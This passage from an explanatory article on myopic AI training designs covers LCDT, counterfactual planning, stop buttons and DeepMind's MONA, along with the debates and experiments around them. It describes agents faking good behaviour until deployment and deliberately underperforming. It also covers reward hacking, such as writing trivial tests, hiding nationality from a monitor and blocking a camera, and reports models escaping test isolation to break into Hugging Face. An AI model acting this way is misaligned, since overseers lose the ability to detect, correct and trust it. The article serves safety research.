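| Fail four times on purpose | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Imitate the person each time | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A causal decision theorist fails on purpose. For an LCDT agent in the first round, the only paths from its choice to the last prize run through the person's later choice and its own later choices. With those paths cut, matching now gains 1 and leaves the expected last prize unchanged by its calculation, so the agent imitates in each of the first four rounds. With n rounds and a last prize of 2n, failing on purpose earns 2n and imitation earns 2n − 1, so the LCDT agent earns one point less however long the game lasts.

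LCDT protects only the agent's own choice, though. If developers ran many agents through all five rounds and kept those with the highest totals, agents that failed on purpose would beat the LCDT agent by 10 to 9.

### Defecting while someone is watching

Another problem concerns an agent that behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. The agent goes through training steps and then deployment steps, and can't tell which step it has reached. At each step, it cooperates or defects. Defecting in training earns 1, and an overseer then stops the agent. Defecting in deployment earns 4, and cooperating to the end earns 0.

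With one step of each kind, an agent that defects with probability p expects to earn

p + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p²

This is highest, at about 1.56, when p is 5/8. The agent then gets through training undetected 3/8 of the time. Shimi and Hubinger put p at one third. That is the usual answer to the absent-minded driver, an older puzzle they adapted, but it doesn't follow from the payoffs they describe. With ten deployment steps, the best p falls from 5/8 to about 0.24, and the agent gets through training undetected about 76% of the time.

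For an LCDT agent, cooperating and defecting score the same in training, because the payoff there depends on the overseer, whose decisions the agent treats as beyond its influence. In deployment, defecting earns 4 directly. The agent can't tell whether it is in training or deployment, so it defects at every step, and the overseer catches it on the first one.

Shimi and Hubinger want this result, even though an agent that always cooperated would be better. Hubinger explains in a comment that the aim is an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust it until it behaved well, without worrying that it was only pretending.

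The result depends on the agent's uncertainty about whether it is in training or deployment. If it could recognise training, it would value both actions equally there and might cooperate only because of how it broke ties. It would still defect in deployment. The agent would not intend to deceive anyone, but developers could learn nothing from its good behaviour in training about how it would act in deployment.

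### Changing itself

In several of the problems, the agent can first choose which algorithm its later self will run. An ordinary causal agent uses this choice when its task is to imitate HCH, an imagined hierarchy in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. The agent predicts the hierarchy's answers with an internal model, and it makes its task easier by altering the model so that the simulated people always give the same answer.

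An LCDT agent gains nothing from this alteration, because it would work through the simulated people's decisions and the agent's own later decision, all of which are agent nodes. Shimi and Hubinger expect the agent to do whatever takes the least effort, which is to leave everything alone. Hubinger argues that, for the same reason, it would never choose to stop following LCDT. It can know that the missing arrows exist in reality, but its decision rule gives it no reason to act on that knowledge.

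Shimi and Hubinger also tried other rules and rejected them:

| Rule | How it differs from LCDT | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT[N] | cuts a path only after it has passed N agent nodes | with N = 1, the agent already fails on purpose in the repeated game and modifies itself in most problems that allow it |
| Symmetric CDT | also cuts the arrows between other agents | the agent can't predict people who influence one another, such as those in HCH |
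| Nash LCDT | assumes other agents will make the decisions that are worst for it | the agent sees no difference between its options in several problems |
| Nash CDT | cuts nothing, but assumes others will respond to its action in the worst way | the agent is even more paranoid than under Nash LCDT |

### What the agent can no longer do

The drawback of cutting these paths is clearest when a person judges the agent's answer. If a fixed program compares the answer with the correct one, no other agent is on the path from the answer to utility, and an LCDT agent answers correctly. If a person reads the answer and decides whether to approve it, LCDT cuts the arrow from the answer to the person. The agent then expects the same utility from every answer, so it has no reason to give the correct one even when it knows it.

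In a comment on the proposal, Koen Holtman applied it to reinforcement learning. An LCDT agent whose reward comes directly from a person would not respond to that reward. One whose reward comes from a sensor might do well and have little reason to manipulate bystanders, but it would often misjudge how they react to it.

Shimi and Hubinger accept that their agent can't ask someone to open a door. They argue that it could still be useful for simulating people or a hierarchy such as HCH. The agent's utility would depend only on whether its output matched what the simulated system would have said. The agent could affect the match directly through its output, without changing anyone's decision.

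Such a simulator might have to reason about long-term plans, since a person it simulates may be making them, but only to predict what the person would say next. It would gain nothing by making that person more predictable. If the simulated person were deceptive, the output could be too, though the simulator would add no deception of its own. HCH therefore has to be trustworthy, and Shimi is less sure than Hubinger that it would be. Holtman also worries that small errors in the model of a person could grow as simulated people consult one another.

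They expect such a simulator to be easier to inspect than a network trained to act like HCH, because it has to contain an explicit causal model. A commenter replied that the model might be a single box that turns questions into answers, which could be as opaque as any network. Shimi thought a competitive agent would have to model the person as a set of smaller parts, but said he needed to think more about it.

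### LCDT as counterfactual planning

Holtman had already developed a general method for designing such agents in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. The method uses two models. The learning world describes how the agent really interacts with its surroundings and what it records. The planning world is a deliberately inaccurate copy. The agent works out its best action in the planning world, then performs that action in the real world.

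LCDT fits this scheme because it plans in a causal influence diagram with some of the arrows into agent nodes removed. As Holtman explains in a comment, cutting these arrows removes the agent's instrumental control incentive over later decisions.

Other edits give other safety mechanisms. One agent in the paper plans only N steps ahead, although it runs indefinitely. Another has a stop button that exists in the learning world but does nothing in the planning world. It therefore plans as if it would keep acting after someone pressed the button, and has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing it. It also stops after a set time, or when its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a limit, which could be a sign that its power is growing too fast.

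An agent can still have an indirect reason to control the button. An agent that makes paperclips might threaten people into helping it, and threats work better on people who can't reach the button. An LCDT agent would have no reason to make such threats, because they work only by changing people's decisions.

An older method, utility indifference, changes the agent's utility but not the causal model. The designers add a balancing term that compensates the agent for being stopped. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and stopping is worth 2, they add 8 when someone presses the stop button. The agent then gains nothing by preventing the press or by causing it. Holtman earlier used a balancing term to build an agent that accepts new reward functions through an input terminal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* gets exactly the same behaviour by editing the planning world so that later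 rewards come from the present reward function.

Shimi and Hubinger had suggested that LCDT's indifference to self-modification might be related to this work. Holtman replied that it definitely is, and pointed to a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction or shutdown. But the paper on counterfactual planning has a stricter definition of indifference, which LCDT doesn't meet. An agent is indifferent to a variable X if

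expected utility with X given any distribution D = expected utility as before, for every D

An LCDT agent whose utility depends on a person's approval would score higher in its model if the person always approved. In this sense the agent isn't indifferent to approval, but it has no reason to try to win it.

This difference matters for a stop button. Suppose a person will press the button with probability 0.2, cutting the power to machines that would otherwise produce 10 paperclips. An LCDT agent treats the person's decision as fixed, but it can still disconnect the button's wire, and no agent lies on the path from the wire to the machines. Disconnecting it raises the expected output from 8 to 10 paperclips. If the button instead worked only by changing the agent's own later decisions, LCDT would cut this path and the agent would leave the wire connected. An agent with a suitable balancing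 term would have no reason to disconnect the wire in either case.

### Which prior

Shimi and Hubinger don't specify how the agent should form the prior over its own action. Holtman notes that the prior could depend on earlier events or ignore them, and suggests letting designers tune this. Some priors would do more to suppress manipulation, while others would keep the agent more effective. Because averaging over ten later decisions would make the diagram enormous, he also suggests replacing each agent node with a new node that predicts the decision from earlier events.

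Holtman initially thought a realistic prior could lead an LCDT agent to deceive someone. In his example, an agent shoots at a goal and kicks better to the left, so the goalkeeper expects it to kick left. The agent therefore kicks right. Shimi pointed out that the two choose at the same moment, so the kick can't influence the keeper's choice. There is no causal link for LCDT to cut, and the prior plays no part. Holtman withdrew the claim and said the prior would matter only if the keeper's knowledge depended on the agent's earlier actions.

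The prior does matter if the keeper can react. Suppose the keeper reads the agent's run-up and always goes to the correct corner, and that the chances of scoring are:

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent kicks left | 60% | 90% |
| Agent kicks right | 90% | 40% |

An ordinary causal agent kicks left and scores 60% of the time. If an LCDT agent's prior gives kicking left a probability of 0.8, its model has the keeper going left 80% of the time. The agent then expects to score 80% of the time by kicking right and 66% by kicking left. It kicks right, but the keeper follows, and the agent scores only 40% of the time. With an even prior, it expects to score 75% of the time by kicking left and 65% by kicking right, so it kicks left, which is the better choice. Holtman had recommended a random prior for a different reason, which was to remove the advantage of doing something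 unexpected.

### A person flying a burnt kite

Almost anything an agent does changes what somebody else can do. A commenter illustrated the difficulty using the example of a person flying a kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesture angrily, and the agent can burn it. If the agent's prior gives burning the kite a probability of 0.1, the cut requires the agent to believe there is a 0.9 probability that the person will have a kite to fly, even while it considers burning the kite.

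The commenter saw two options. The agent could assume that burning the kite has no effect, but then it would have to assume the same about nearly all its actions. Or it could accept a model that contradicts itself, in which the kite is almost certainly gone but the person is probably still flying it.

Hubinger accepted the contradiction. It arises only when the agent makes a decision, so it doesn't stop the agent from learning an accurate model, and he saw no harm in it for an agent whose job is to simulate HCH. Holtman added that a causal model produces some score for every action. After the kite burned, the person in the model would be miming, perhaps holding a rope attached to nothing. But the scores might be meaningless, because the structural functions would receive inputs unlike any the agent had learned from.

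Holtman considers his own planning worlds more coherent, because they change the software the agent runs and leave the physical world as it is. The people in them can still behave strangely. In his simulations of an agent whose input terminal didn't work in its planning world, the people in that world ended up attacking the agent.

The contradiction also makes decisions depend on how someone draws the diagram, even when two diagrams describe the same facts. Suppose an agent could delete itself to free disk space. If the diagram has an arrow straight from deletion to free space, deletion looks useful, because the agent assumes that its later decisions will be the same anyway. If the path instead runs through the space its later self takes up, and the diagram counts that space as part of the later self, cutting the path removes the benefit.

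Hubinger replied that such an agent would delete itself in training, where developers could see and correct the behavior. The commenter objected that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of harm to people in exchange for a tiny gain on a causal path that doesn't run through them, so with almost any goal there would be too much to correct. Hubinger answered that an agent whose only goal was to match HCH's output would have no such gains to pursue.

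The commenter also suggested that the diagram could include a node for the changes an action makes to other agents' options, with all further consequences passing through it. If the rule treated this node as part of an agent, the contradiction would disappear, but the agent would then expect most of its actions to have almost no effect.

### Agents inside the simulation

An accurate simulation of a person answers every question as the person would. If the person's behaviour makes them an agent, the simulation seems to be an agent too. An LCDT agent would then assume it couldn't influence its own simulation of the person, and would misjudge any change it made to improve that simulation.

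Hubinger called this a real concern. He suggested that the agent would try to simulate people without creating agents, which might even be safer, but said this might be impossible to do efficiently. The commenter replied that a simulation made of parts that aren't agents could still be an agent as a whole, just as a person is. The commenter also suggested ranking LCDT agents and letting each influence those ranked above it, but doubted that this would help. In a later discussion, a critic agreed that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove, but expected the agent to be too broken to do anything useful.

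### Ways around the cut

The cut fails if an LCDT agent's model describes a person without marking them as an agent. The LCDT agent might represent someone as a network of nerve cells and look for inputs that produce the behaviour it wants. It could likewise represent its later self as a set of logic gates. Shimi and Hubinger say that none of their guarantees hold in this case. When a commenter raised this problem, Shimi replied that the model would have to record that the parts together form an agent. Training might also favour models without marked agents, since they leave more ways to gain utility.

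An LCDT agent can also change what a person's decision leads to. Suppose a person presses button A 90% of the time, and only button B produces a paperclip. If the agent swaps the wires, its model predicts a 90% chance of a paperclip instead of 10%. This tricks the person, although the agent hasn't tried to influence which button they press.

Shimi answered that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so overseers could discover it in training. The commenter agreed that the agent wouldn't try to hide it, but argued that if developers kept training against every trick they noticed, only the ones they hadn't noticed would be left.

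Other effects don't pass through any agent. An LCDT agent might lay the foundations of a paperclip factory and leave the rest to its later self. Suppose laying the foundations lowers its utility by 1 and a finished factory raises it by 10. The agent treats its later self's decision to continue as beyond its influence, but it knows the foundations will still be there if its later self does continue. Starting is therefore worthwhile if the agent's prior probability that its later self will continue is above 0.1.

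Designers could prevent this with a prior under which the agent does nothing after its current action. A commenter objected that the agent would then have no reason to gather information or think a problem through in several steps. Shimi agreed that an agent that solves problems directly would have this difficulty, but thought that a simulator could still reason at length.

A hostile system could exploit such paths too. It might run a thousand simulated copies of the LCDT agent and reward each one for a particular action. If the agent thought it was probably one of the copies, it might take that action in the real world. The program that gives the reward can be too simple to count as an agent, so the cut wouldn't block the path through it.

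### Where the model comes from

LCDT governs how an agent chooses once it has a causal model, so most of the agent's capability has to come from whatever built the model. If the designers already have an accurate simulation of HCH, an agent that copies the simulation's output adds little. If the agent has to learn the simulation by deciding what to study, LCDT gives it little reason to study, because the benefit comes through its own later decisions, which LCDT treats as beyond its influence.

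An ordinary training algorithm could build the model instead. This fits Shimi and Hubinger's point that the cut applies only when the agent decides, but the rule then doesn't restrict what the algorithm produces. Training might also favour an inaccurate model whose errors cancel those introduced by the cut. An agent with such a model could still gain by influencing people. Developers could reduce this risk by testing the model's accuracy separately from the agent's performance.

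No one appears to have built an LCDT agent or tested the rule in an experiment, though other posts were still linking to the proposal in April 2026. Shimi and Hubinger suggested implementing the rule on top of a learned world model, and checking whether a trained system's behaviour fits it. They warned that this check could miss systems that are myopic in some other way. Holtman suggested testing the rule on standard reinforcement-learning problems with many steps. He expected it to impair planning severely on these problems, to a degree that depends partly on the prior.

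## A language model rewarded one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested an idea related to LCDT on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the 2022 work on path-specific objectives.) Training credits each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later, but never with what actually happens afterwards.

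The forecast is meant to fix the main weakness of a learner with a discount factor of 0. Such a learner has no reason to take the first step of a long task, because the benefit arrives too late to count. An overseer who can see that the step is useful can reward it immediately. Uesato and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world in much the same way, using one-step approval.

### One-step and multi-step reward hacking

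An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single step by telling users what they want to hear, which is known as sycophancy. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might write an easy test for its own code and then write bad code that passes it.

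MONA is designed to prevent only multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the harder problem, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long series of steps can lead to situations that no human has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, but MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

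### The two objectives

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Some invented numbers for a program that writes its own tests show the difference:

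| First step | Approval of the tests | Reward for the code at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easier. Under MONA, only the overseer's approval counts at the first step, so training favours thorough tests. Trivial tests only have to look slightly worse to the overseer, who doesn't have to know that they lead to cheating.

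To train a language model this way, engineers let it work through the whole task, cut the record into one-step episodes, and apply a standard learning algorithm to each. Rewarding every step is not enough if the model is still trained on the sum of the rewards. David Lindner, who worked on the paper, told Filan (2025) that "process supervision" now usually means training on that sum. The ordinary agent in the table is trained that way, and it chooses the trivial tests.

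### Which incentives disappear

By the paper's Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive over the next state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has this incentive over later states and rewards.

The proof uses the path criterion. In the ordinary agent's diagram, the action affects the next state, which affects the states after it, and each of these affects a reward that counts as utility. For the MONA agent, the only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval. Later states and rewards come after both, so no path leads from the action through them to utility. The paths show only that the remaining incentives are possible.

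Rewarding the model one step at a time cuts the links from later rewards to utility, as a discount factor of 0 does. The designers therefore don't have to divide the world into delicate and robust state or impute what would have happened under a default action. But they also cut every path through the future, including the useful ones, and the overseer's forecast has to make up for the loss.

The approval is still a utility node, so the agent has an incentive to influence whoever gives it, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. MONA does not prevent sycophancy or other manipulation within one step. The theorem also covers only the loop that trains the agent, so a company that picked among several MONA agents by their long-run results could restore the incentive that MONA removes.

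In a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add two further limits. A series of steps that each look best to the overseer could still end in a hack. A model that has picked up a goal of its own might also reason its way to an action that commits its later selves to that goal. The training gives it no incentive to do this, but might still select a model that does if the tendency comes along with useful abilities.

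### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems (649 for training and 500 for evaluation). The model first wrote ten tests for a problem. A second, fixed copy of Gemini rated whether each test was valid and correct, but had no instructions to check how well the tests covered the problem. The model then wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

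They trained ten copies with each method, using identical rewards. After about 500 training updates, the ordinary copies were hacking the reward. When asked for a function that sorts a list, one copy wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The penalty was 0.002 per character, so leaving out the call to the sorting function raised the reward by about 0.016. Later in training, these copies settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

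The MONA models earned less of the measured reward but did better on good held-out tests. On the sorting problem, the MONA model simply sorted the list. Both kinds of model had tried the hack during training, so the MONA models' success wasn't due to their never having found it.

Filan asked why the model trained with MONA avoided trivial tests. If the rater looked only at correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, so training would favour neither. Lindner answered that the rater probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions, much as a person would find ten identical tests odd. He also thought the model was unlikely to start out writing trivial ones. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness. Both methods used the same rater, so the comparison still shows that counting later rewards caused the hack. But without a detector,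 how well MONA works depends on whether bad first steps look at least slightly worse to the overseer, and the experiment didn't vary this.

One hack needs only the second step. After writing good tests, the model can write code that looks up the expected answer to each one. This happened in some runs, and the researchers discouraged it through the length penalty, since such code is long. They had to notice the hack before they could patch it, and MONA removes that need only for multi-step hacks.

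### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second experiment, the same model summarised invented loan applications and then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time. They wanted decisions that ignored nationality. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini, penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

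Over five runs with each method, models trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. Models trained the ordinary way scored close to 1, although the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to pass nationality to its later step in a form the monitor didn't detect.

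In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary model still used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers suspect that Gemini tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this influenced the strategies it tried. If so, removing the monitor's penalty wouldn't prevent a model from hiding such information.

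MONA's second step still rewards any use of nationality. Filan pointed out that a summary might accidentally contain traces of it, which the model would then have an incentive to use in the decision step. Lindner thought that stronger training might teach the model to find such traces in this task, where it needs only a single yes-or-no fact, but that such accidents would be much rarer when a hack depends on more information.

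### Blocking a camera

The researchers found it too hard to design long language-model tasks in which reward hacking would be easy to see, so the third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early if the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both, and the second box adds more reward than the extra steps could subtract.

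The researchers varied the horizon, meaning the number of steps whose rewards count towards each choice. A one-step horizon is MONA, and a horizon that covers the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. The one-step agent didn't block the camera, and blocking became more common as the horizon grew. A version with small neural networks, averaged over ten runs, showed a similar difference. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises the published data from that version. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA.

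MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it. The agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned the intended behaviour in about as many updates as an untrained agent. An agent that starts out always hacking can't have avoided the hack by luck, so the incentive must have changed.

However, the approval came from a policy that the researchers had computed with the correct reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. The result shows that a one-step agent will follow a good overseer when the ordinary reward favours a hack. It provides little evidence about what happens when the overseer doesn't know how to do the task.

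To simulate a worse overseer, the researchers added random noise to the approval. The one-step agent then did the task less reliably and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it blocked the camera less often than an agent with very noisy approval. This supports the method's design, which relies on the short horizon for safety and on approval for competence.

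The team also built a task in which two models bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no stable hack, the task couldn't test whether MONA would prevent one.

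### When the approval depends on outcomes

The theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. An overseer may want to add one, because what actually happened is usually a better guide than a forecast. The researchers tested adding such an arrow on the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval, instead of asking a language model to rate the summary. The hack returned, and decisions again depended on the applicant's nationality.

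Under this arrangement, the summary can't gain by coordinating with the model's own later self, but it can still gain by influencing the frozen copy. LCDT would cut this path too, since the copy's decision is an agent node. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce the approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer's forecast of finishing the task personally after this action | The overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan |
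| The overseer's forecast of the action's value if the agent continues | The agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see |
| A forecast by a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward that comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
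| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Incentives are the same as in ordinary training, except for hacks that the simulator can't represent |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases and used it for the main experiments with language models. The frozen copy is an example of the fourth method.

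Filan, building on an argument that Richard Ngo made against myopic training in 2020, argued that an accurate forecast can cause the same trouble if the overseer foresees a good-looking result but not the bad way in which the agent will reach it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward from a hack won't approve its first step, and neither will one who foresees the reward and understands where it comes from. For example, if the agent hands part of its task to another company with instructions to maximise profit, the overseer may be able to predict that profits will rise but not the fraud behind them. Lindner agreed that MONA could fail in such a case, but thought that people who can predict an outcome well will usually also see what is wrong with the path to it.

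According to the paper's mathematics, MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the reward that an optimal agent would go on to collect, so looking one step ahead needn't make an agent less capable. But if the reward is wrong, the optimal agent is the one that hacks it, and an overseer who forecast that reward perfectly would teach the agent to hack it. MONA therefore protects against reward hacking only where the approval leaves out some of the reward that a hack would bring.

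### How long a step should be

A step can be one click, one reply or an hour of work. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies, but they also turn multi-step hacks into single-step hacks, and MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something people couldn't undo. For a research assistant, this might mean rating its approach after an hour instead of judging its results after a day.

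Designers can also keep the steps short and lengthen the horizon. In another version of the grid, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without the agent hacking. Outside an experiment, though, nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack will take.

A shorter horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. In an example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because looking only two steps ahead happens to be misleading. Similarly, an agent can reach a hack longer than its horizon if the first steps are rewarded in themselves. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for the hack, but it means they can't prove that a given horizon rules out longer hacks.

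The overseer may not be able to judge short steps. A commenter on the blog post imagined a system that uses a computer and gets a rating for every small action. It might learn to impress the judges without getting anything done. Rohin Shah replied that if the system were booking a restaurant table, an overseer would sometimes approve a wrong click, but would then see the mistake in the record and approve going back. He also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action. His answer concerned fairly weak systems, and a stronger one might be better at making a bad action look good.

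### Strategies the overseer can't foresee

The method's drawback is that the agent won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see in advance why the strategy is good. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues cite this example and think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

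Filan wasn't sure the example was that clear. The commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it, and many other surprising moves by Go programs make sense after looking about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to measure how far the program could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to allow clearly superhuman performance, because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. For example, he can recognise that a student's research proposal is excellent even when he couldn't have written it.

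The paper proves a modest version of this. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn, an agent that optimises it perfectly does at least as well as the expert, while an agent that only imitates the expert can at best match them. The proof measures success by the given reward and assumes that the overseer knows that future reward exactly.

A commenter asked for a comparison with letting the overseer choose the actions. A member of the team replied that the models' true scores had risen during training on both language tasks, so they had learned something the frozen starting model couldn't do. The loan task is the better evidence, because in the programming task the model began with instructions to perform badly, which the rater did not have.

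The two language tasks may also have made the loss look small. Filan noticed that nothing in the loan task rewarded the MONA model for putting useful information into its summary. Lindner explained that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the model could easily repeat everything relevant. In a task whose first step must carefully prepare for the second, the model would prepare well only if the overseer rewarded that preparation.

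### Use and follow-up work

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA. They reasoned that those systems could do only limited harm and that people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking, so MONA's loss of performance wasn't justified. They recommended more monitoring instead, but warned against using a weak monitor's output as a reward in ordinary training. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

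The case for waiting has since weakened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists reinforcement learning among the areas where OpenAI plans to improve alignment.

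Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, is "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The difference between MONA and ordinary multi-step training matters more for agents that act over many steps. Lindner most wanted to see MONA tested on such agents in realistic settings, since nobody would build a programming assistant the way the experiment did. The team had tried more realistic tasks but couldn't get ordinary multi-step training to work on them at the time, and has since moved on to other projects.

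Heath, an independent researcher, examined where the approval comes from. He kept the camera grid but replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would lead to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

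These were small pilots, mostly with a single run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may only reflect how little it had learned. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring back the hack.

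## One decision under different cuts

Each method so far has come with an example that suits it, which makes the methods hard to compare, so this section puts several agents in the same situation. Suppose a recommender earns 1 for every click. A user clicks with probability 0.2 by default, 0.5 if the content is better, 0.8 if the recommender has reshaped the user's taste, and 0.9 if both. The recommender can show a plain list (the default action), improve the content or reshape the taste. It can also save bandwidth, which is worth 0.1 and has no effect on the user.

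In the diagram, the action has arrows to content, taste and bandwidth. Content and taste have arrows to the click, which is the user's decision and therefore an agent node. The click and bandwidth have arrows to utility.

| Action | Real value, which an ordinary agent maximises | Path-specific score | LCDT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the plain list | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Improve content | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.425 |
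| Reshape taste | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Save bandwidth | 0.3 | 0.3 | **0.525** |

The ordinary agent reshapes the user's taste. For the path-specific agent, the designers cut the arrow from the action to taste and score each action as if it left the user's taste where the plain list would. Reshaping then scores no higher than the plain list, so this agent improves the content. Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect. Here the effect through taste is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which the path-specific score leaves out.

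The LCDT agent cuts the arrows from content and taste to the click. With a uniform prior over its own four actions, it expects a click with probability (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.425 whatever it does. It still expects its choice to affect bandwidth, so it saves bandwidth. It expects to earn 0.525 but actually earns 0.3.

A better prior wouldn't help, because any given prior adds the same amount to each of the four scores. If the agent correctly predicted that it would save bandwidth, it would impute a click probability of 0.2 and expect 0.3, which is what it gets, but it would still see no advantage in better content.

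### Changing the example

Small changes to the situation or to what the designers specify can change what the agents do. Each entry shows what the agent chooses and what it actually earns.

| Change | Path-specific agent | LCDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | improves content, 0.5 | saves bandwidth, 0.3 |
| Better content also reshapes taste | improves content, 0.9 | saves bandwidth, 0.3 |
| The designers don't list taste as delicate | reshapes taste, 0.8 | saves bandwidth, 0.3 |
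| The model doesn't mark the user as an agent | improves content, 0.5 | reshapes taste, 0.8 |
| The designers list content as delicate too | saves bandwidth, 0.3 | saves bandwidth, 0.3 |
| The model also marks the program that measures bandwidth as an agent | improves content, 0.5 | has no preference |
| A new action makes the user anxious, and anxious users click with probability 0.7 | makes the user anxious, 0.7 | saves bandwidth, 0.3 |

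If improving the content also changes the user's taste, the path-specific agent changes that taste without aiming to. It still gives improving the content a score of 0.5, and would choose it even if taste stayed the same. An ordinary agent would also improve the content, because that now earns 0.9 and changing taste directly earns 0.8, so someone who saw only this decision could not tell the two agents apart.

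A path-specific agent acts like an ordinary agent if taste is left off its list of delicate variables, and so does an LCDT agent if its model doesn't mark the user as an agent. The second omission can leave more unprotected, because the LCDT agent can then gain from anything that influences the user's clicks, while the path-specific agent may still have protection for other variables.

The reverse holds when the designers correctly mark the user as an agent. The designers of a path-specific agent have to think of each way it could exploit the user, and in the last row they have missed anxiety. The designers of an LCDT agent only have to mark the user, because taste, anxiety and anything else about the user can bring in clicks only through the user's decision to click.

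That protection covers people's decisions but not their other states. Suppose an advertiser's program also pays 0.3 for each user whose watch records a faster pulse at the sight of certain products, and that reshaping a user's taste has this effect. The path from taste through pulse to payment contains no decision. The LCDT agent now scores reshaping at 0.725 and saving bandwidth at 0.525, so it reshapes the user's taste even though the click is correctly marked as a decision. The path-specific agent still improves the content.

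### What the designers have to specify

Both agents need a correct causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues think this requirement is less demanding than it seems, because many causal relationships follow from how designers build an agent and its objective. The recommender's company knows that clicks cause reward, since it wrote the program that counts them. But it has to discover how posts affect taste, and the answer may change as users get older or move to another service. Everitt and colleagues also note that causal diagrams are poor at representing relationships that change over time.

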